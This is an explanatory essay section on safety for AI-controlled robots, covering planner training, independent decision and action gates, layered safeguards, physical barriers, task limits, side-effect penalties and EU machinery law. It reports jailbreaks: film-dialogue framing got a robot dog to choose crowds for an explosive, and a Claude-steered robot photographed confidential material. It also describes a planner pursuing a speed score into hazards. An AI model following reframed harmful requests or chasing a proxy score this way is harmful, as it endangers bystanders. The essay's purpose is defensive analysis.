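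### Training the planner to refuse and foresee harm

Only the planner has enough information to work out that a man with a tremor needs a half-full mug with a lid. Training also affects every plan the robot makes, including plans for situations that no written rule covers. Kim and colleagues argue against relying on training alone, but accept that methods such as learning from human feedback can substantially change a model's behaviour.

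They object that training only makes the planner likely to avoid harm. If the planner misjudges a hazard unlike anything in its training, nothing else in the robot stops the bad plan from reaching the motors.

Training for conversation may also carry over poorly to robots. The Physical AI Safety Institute's *The Case for Physical AI Safety* cites a test in which Claude, Anthropic's language model, was steering a robot and photographed confidential material when a user asked, although the same model refuses to output a user's secrets as text. The institute adds that manufacturers have good reasons to run the model on the robot itself, since this avoids delays and lost connections, but that doing so makes it easier for someone to retrain the model and remove its refusals.

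Barez and his colleagues in the United States used only text to get past the refusals of AI-controlled robots. The robots they tested rejected commands such as "hit that person". But when the researchers presented a request as dialogue for a film, a commercial robot dog picked out crowds as the best places for an explosive device.

How much training helps depends on why the planner goes wrong. It should help most with mistakes, since planners in the CAPSafe benchmark avoided far more hazards once they had guidance about them. It also helps against harmful instructions, until someone finds a wording that gets past the training. A wrong goal is harder to fix this way because it often comes from the training itself, as with the tea robot that was scored on how many seconds it took.

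According to the essay *Open questions in physical AI safety*, the case for enforcing safety outside the model would be weaker if trained-in safety were shown to hold up in real use, in unfamiliar situations and under deliberate attack. The film-dialogue trick suggests that current planners are some way from meeting that standard.

### Separate modules for motion and for decisions

Kim and colleagues add human-centred safety to action safety (keeping to physical limits) and decision safety (choosing behaviour that suits the situation). Human-centred safety means that people find the robot predictable, understandable and trustworthy over a long period. The robot might carry a kettle behind the visitor's chair at a permitted distance, on its way to a sensible place, but if she doesn't expect it there, she may still lean back into it.

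They argue that no single mechanism can provide all three. A language model that judges plans is too slow to prevent a collision, and a filter on movements cannot assess whether a plan makes sense. They therefore propose a separate safety system that shares no parameters or training objectives with the planner. Its monitors assess risk throughout the robot's software. A decision gate blocks dangerous plans and asks for a new plan or clarification, and an action gate corrects commands just before they reach the motors. The planner cannot bypass either gate.

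Their main example is a robot carrying a hot pan to the counter when a child walks towards its path. A decision gate with a fixed rule about hot objects near children would reject the plan, and the robot would freeze while holding the pan. In their design, the monitors instead set a region around the child that the robot must stay out of, with a radius of, for example, 1.0 metre for a hot object and 0.3 metres for an ordinary one. The action gate slows the robot and steers it to a more distant place to put the pan down. The decision gate lets the plan continue as long as the action gate can keep the robot outside the region.

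This thought experiment doesn't justify the word "necessary" in the paper's title, because it shows how two coordinated gates could protect the child but not that a well-trained single model would fail to. The example also ends when the robot puts the pan down. After that, the action gate has nothing to control, so the child's safety depends on whether the decision gate approved a place that will still be out of her reach ten minutes later.

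Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a gate built on a foundation model may share training data with the planner and therefore make the same errors. A large model may also take too long to decide, so the action gate needs a cautious fallback while it waits. *Open questions in physical AI safety* adds that a decision gate needs a plan it can read. Some newer systems plan inside a world model's compressed representation and never produce a sentence for the gate to check.

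### Context at every layer

In the journal *Science Robotics*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond alignment*, argue that robots need layered safeguards that take context into account. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) summarises their three recommendations:

- Developers should give the planner explicit written rules, for example in the standing instructions that it receives before any request.
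- They should put safety checks at several stages of the robot's software, so that one failure is less likely to compromise the whole robot.
- They should train models on data about when an action is safe and when it isn't.

Unlike Kim and colleagues, they count the planner's own rules and training among the defences. This seems sensible because a planner that proposes fewer bad plans leaves fewer for the gates to catch.

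Layers can share a weakness, though, just as a planner and its judge can. If three layers each miss 10% of hazards and their misses are independent, only 0.1% of hazards get past all three. But if all three rely on cameras that don't pick up the toddler in 2% of cases, the combined miss rate is about 2.1%, and a fourth layer using the same cameras would barely lower it.

Some of the same researchers have tried to make a robot work out the context for itself. In *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026) point out that the same hallway may call for different behaviour when it is crowded, when it is empty and during an emergency. Their system, CORE, reasons about the situation while the robot operates, then enforces the limits it arrives at.

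Some of the relevant context isn't visible. *Open questions in physical AI safety* gives the example of breaking a patient's ribs, which is correct during cardiopulmonary resuscitation and a crime otherwise, though the force and the fracture are identical. The essay asks whether robots need a separate channel through which people declare their purpose and authority. This would help a nurse, but a man who wants a knife to stab somebody could lie and say he is making dinner.

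### Barriers that work when the AI is wrong

Barez co-wrote *Beyond alignment*, but his own article emphasizes protection that doesn't depend on the AI's judgment. He wants no-entry zones around people and a physical emergency brake. He argues that no factory test can predict what a model will decide to do with an unfamiliar object in somebody's kitchen. A barrier that responds only to distance is unaffected by film dialogue, mistakes or a badly chosen score.

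Direct blows caused most of the robot deaths recorded in American workplaces, and barriers and ordinary motion checks prevent most such blows. These protections also slow events down. Suppose the robot carries the kettle 4 metres from the stove to the low table. The trip takes 4 seconds at 1 metre per second and 16 seconds at 0.25 metres per second. A visitor who notices the toddler when the robot is halfway there has 8 seconds to intervene at the slower speed, instead of 2. Slowness also helps plan monitors. If a monitor takes 2 seconds to check a plan, the slower robot moves only half a metre in that time, compared with 2 metres for the faster one.

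The extra time helps only while the robot is moving and somebody is paying attention. Motion checks still don't prevent a scald from a slow pour, or most harm that happens after the arm has stopped, whether from an object left in a dangerous place, something another person does later, or a burner the robot left on.

Stopping can itself be dangerous. *Open questions in physical AI safety* notes that a drone that halts falls out of the sky. A robot arm that halts while pouring keeps pouring. The European Union's machinery safety regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires an emergency stop to halt the hazardous process without creating additional risks and, where necessary, to trigger protective movements. On the tea robot, the emergency stop would have to tip the kettle upright before the motors lock. The regulation also treats emergency stops only as a backup to other protective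 measures.

### Limits on objects, rooms and tasks

A designer can prevent many injuries by limiting what the robot may handle, without predicting who will reach for what. A toddler can't grab boiling water from a robot that never carries it, even if the robot's planner doesn't track where the toddler is.

| Limit | Enforcement without AI | Harm it prevents | Cost to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
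| No blades | A lock on the knife drawer | Cuts and stabs | The robot can't chop vegetables or bring a knife to someone in bed |
| No heat sources | Stove and kettle switches that the gripper can't work | Fires, and scalds from water the robot boiled | Somebody else has to boil the water |
| Closed containers only | A gripper that fits one type of lidded mug | Most spills | Visitors drink through a lid, and nobody gets soup in a bowl |
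| Restricted rooms | A raised threshold that the wheels can't cross | Anything left on the stairs or in the nursery | The robot can't fetch the laundry |
| A short list of tasks | A menu of tested programs instead of free requests | Harm from plans nobody has tested | The robot can't help with anything new |

A weight limit can work the same way. An arm that can lift at most half a kilogram can carry a 0.4-kilogram mug of tea but not a kettle holding a litre of water.

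To weigh such limits, suppose the owner wants three hot drinks a day, or 1,095 a year. Each refusal loses 10 points, as in the earlier example about asking and refusing, and each lidded mug loses 1 point because it is a nuisance to drink from. The earlier example set an injury at 1,000 points, but a toddler's deep scald is far worse, so suppose it loses 100,000. Banning hot drinks then loses 10,950 points a year, which is worthwhile only if the robot would otherwise scald a child more than once every nine years. Requiring a lid loses 1,095 points a year. If the lid prevented every scald, requiring it would be worthwhile even with only one scald every 91 years.

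The ban burdens some owners far more than others. An owner who can't leave his bed and loses 50 points with each refusal would lose 54,750 points a year, so the ban is worthwhile only if the robot would otherwise scald a child more than once every 22 months. The lid is still a small burden for him, as long as he can drink from the mug. This suggests that designers should look for changes to the object before they ban the task.

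These limits work the same way whether the user gave the planner a bad instruction, the planner made a mistake or it is pursuing a wrong goal. They also follow Yudkowsky's advice to list what an AI may do. But a planner scored on speed can still do harm with permitted objects. It can leave a lidded mug on a dark stair, push a linen trolley in front of a door or put an old man's crutch in a cupboard. Limits can also cause harm, since a robot that can't work the stove can't turn off a burner that the owner forgot.

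### Penalties on side effects

Another approach lets the robot handle anything but penalizes it for changing the world more than its task requires. Nobody then has to list the things it shouldn't damage.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) propose one such penalty in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. It measures how much harder the robot has made it to reach other states of the world. Let R(s, x) be γ raised to the number of steps that the robot needs to get from state s to state x, where γ is slightly below 1. If x can't be reached at all, R is zero. The penalty for being in state s instead of a baseline state s′ is

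d = average over all states x of max{0, R(s′, x) − R(s, x)}

The robot then maximises its ordinary reward minus βd, where β sets the strength of the penalty. If the baseline s′ is the robot's starting state, the robot has a reason to stop the owner from eating her own breakfast, because eaten food can't be restored. The researchers therefore prefer to compare each action with doing nothing at that moment.

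Suppose a kitchen has only four states, defined by whether the kettle is on the worktop or the low table and whether an egg is whole or broken. Each possible change takes one step, and γ is 0.95. Moving the kettle to the low table has a penalty of about 0.024, because the robot can put it back in one step. Breaking the egg has a penalty of about 0.49, because the robot cannot undo it. The method therefore penalises breaking an egg to cook breakfast about twenty times as heavily as putting a kettle where a toddler can pull it over.

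A larger β doesn't help. If the low table saves the robot 5 points' worth of time, β has to exceed about 205 before the robot chooses the worktop. At that setting, the penalty for breaking an egg is 100 points.

Attainable utility preservation, from *Conservative Agency* by Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020), measures changes in what the robot could achieve. The designer picks a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be how well the robot could do on goal i if it took action a now and pursued only that goal afterwards, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The penalty is proportional to

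Σ over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

In small simulated grid worlds, random auxiliary goals were enough to stop an agent from pushing a box into a corner where it would be stuck. But putting a kettle on the low table hardly changes what the robot could achieve, so it adds little to the penalty. Even the child's burn adds nothing unless one of the auxiliary goals depends on her.

Relative reachability could penalize the burn, since the robot can't return the child to an unburned state. Krakovna and colleagues also simulate what happens if the robot takes no further action, so that the penalty covers delayed effects, such as a vase that falls some time after a push. For the kettle, this works only if the model includes a toddler who pulls things, which is the same prediction that the filters and plan monitors lacked.

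Both methods seem better suited to breakage the robot causes directly. Either would probably stop Armstrong's cleaning robot from breaking vases of any colour, without a rule about vases. They give the wrong result for small, reversible acts that become dangerous because of what somebody else does next.

### Risk assessment when the planner invents the task

Engineers normally choose between such measures after a risk assessment. Under ISO 12100, the general international standard for machine safety, they first define the machine's limits: what it is for, the space it works in and how long it will last. They then identify the hazards within those limits, estimate how likely and severe each injury is, decide whether the risk is acceptable, and reduce it if it isn't. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to follow much the same steps.

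All of this depends on knowing the task. Suppose a household robot can perform 10 actions on 50 kinds of object in 20 places. It then has 10,000 possible steps and a trillion sequences of three steps. If the manufacturer permits only 2 actions on 5 objects in 3 places, the robot has 30 steps and 27,000 sequences, which engineers could test in simulation. If the planner invents its own tasks, the manufacturer has no list of actions, objects and places to work from, and is left with the trillion sequences.

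The regulation also requires manufacturers to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which it defines as use that may result from "readily predictable human behaviour". That covers an owner asking the robot to carry a full kettle past a toddler. The definition doesn't fit well when the robot's planner generates a plan to block bedroom doors with linen trolleys, because no person suggested it.

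The regulation addresses such machines mainly through the phrase "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The risk assessment must cover hazards that can be foreseen, when the product goes on sale, as part of that behaviour's intended evolution. The control system must not cause the machine to act "beyond its defined task and movement space". In the preamble, the European Union describes advanced machines that can learn new actions while working on defined tasks in structured environments, and it expects later ones to cope with unstructured environments.

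The phrase about a defined task protects people more when the manufacturer defines the task narrowly. If the task is "help around the home", almost any plan falls within it. If it is "carry lidded mugs between the kitchen and the living room", the kettle on the low table falls outside it, and an assessor can test whether the robot complies. The regulation also favours limits of this kind, because manufacturers must first eliminate hazards through the design if they can, then add protective measures, and finally warn users about the remaining risks. A manufacturer would therefore have to consider whether the robot needs to carry open boiling water before relying on a filter or a plan monitor to make that safe.

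The regulation's lists of definitions don't include "self-evolving", and it is unclear whether the term covers a planner that stops learning before it goes on sale but still generates new plans. A stricter assessment procedure applies to self-evolving systems that use machine learning to perform a safety function, such as a learned filter. A planner that only decides where to put the tea may not fall into that category, even though its choice can injure someone.

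The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. In July 2026 the EU removed machinery from the AI Act's directly applicable high-risk rules. The European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) says the aim is to reorganise manufacturers' obligations without removing them, and that the result depends on what the Commission writes. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that workers are left without AI-specific safeguards for about two years. The gap is real, but moving machinery to another law isn't its only cause. The same reform also postponed the AI Act's own rules for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028.

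The kitchen robot may fall outside the Machinery Regulation, which excludes household appliances intended for domestic use if EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment already cover them. *Mähroboter*, a report in the Austrian newspaper Heute, treats robot lawnmowers as covered and says that a mower that learns in use is not allowed to leave its working area. A robot that scrubs corridors in a care home would probably be covered too, since it isn't a domestic appliance. It is less clear whether a wheeled arm that makes tea in a private home counts as a household appliance, and its manufacturer would need to settle that before knowing which safety requirements apply.
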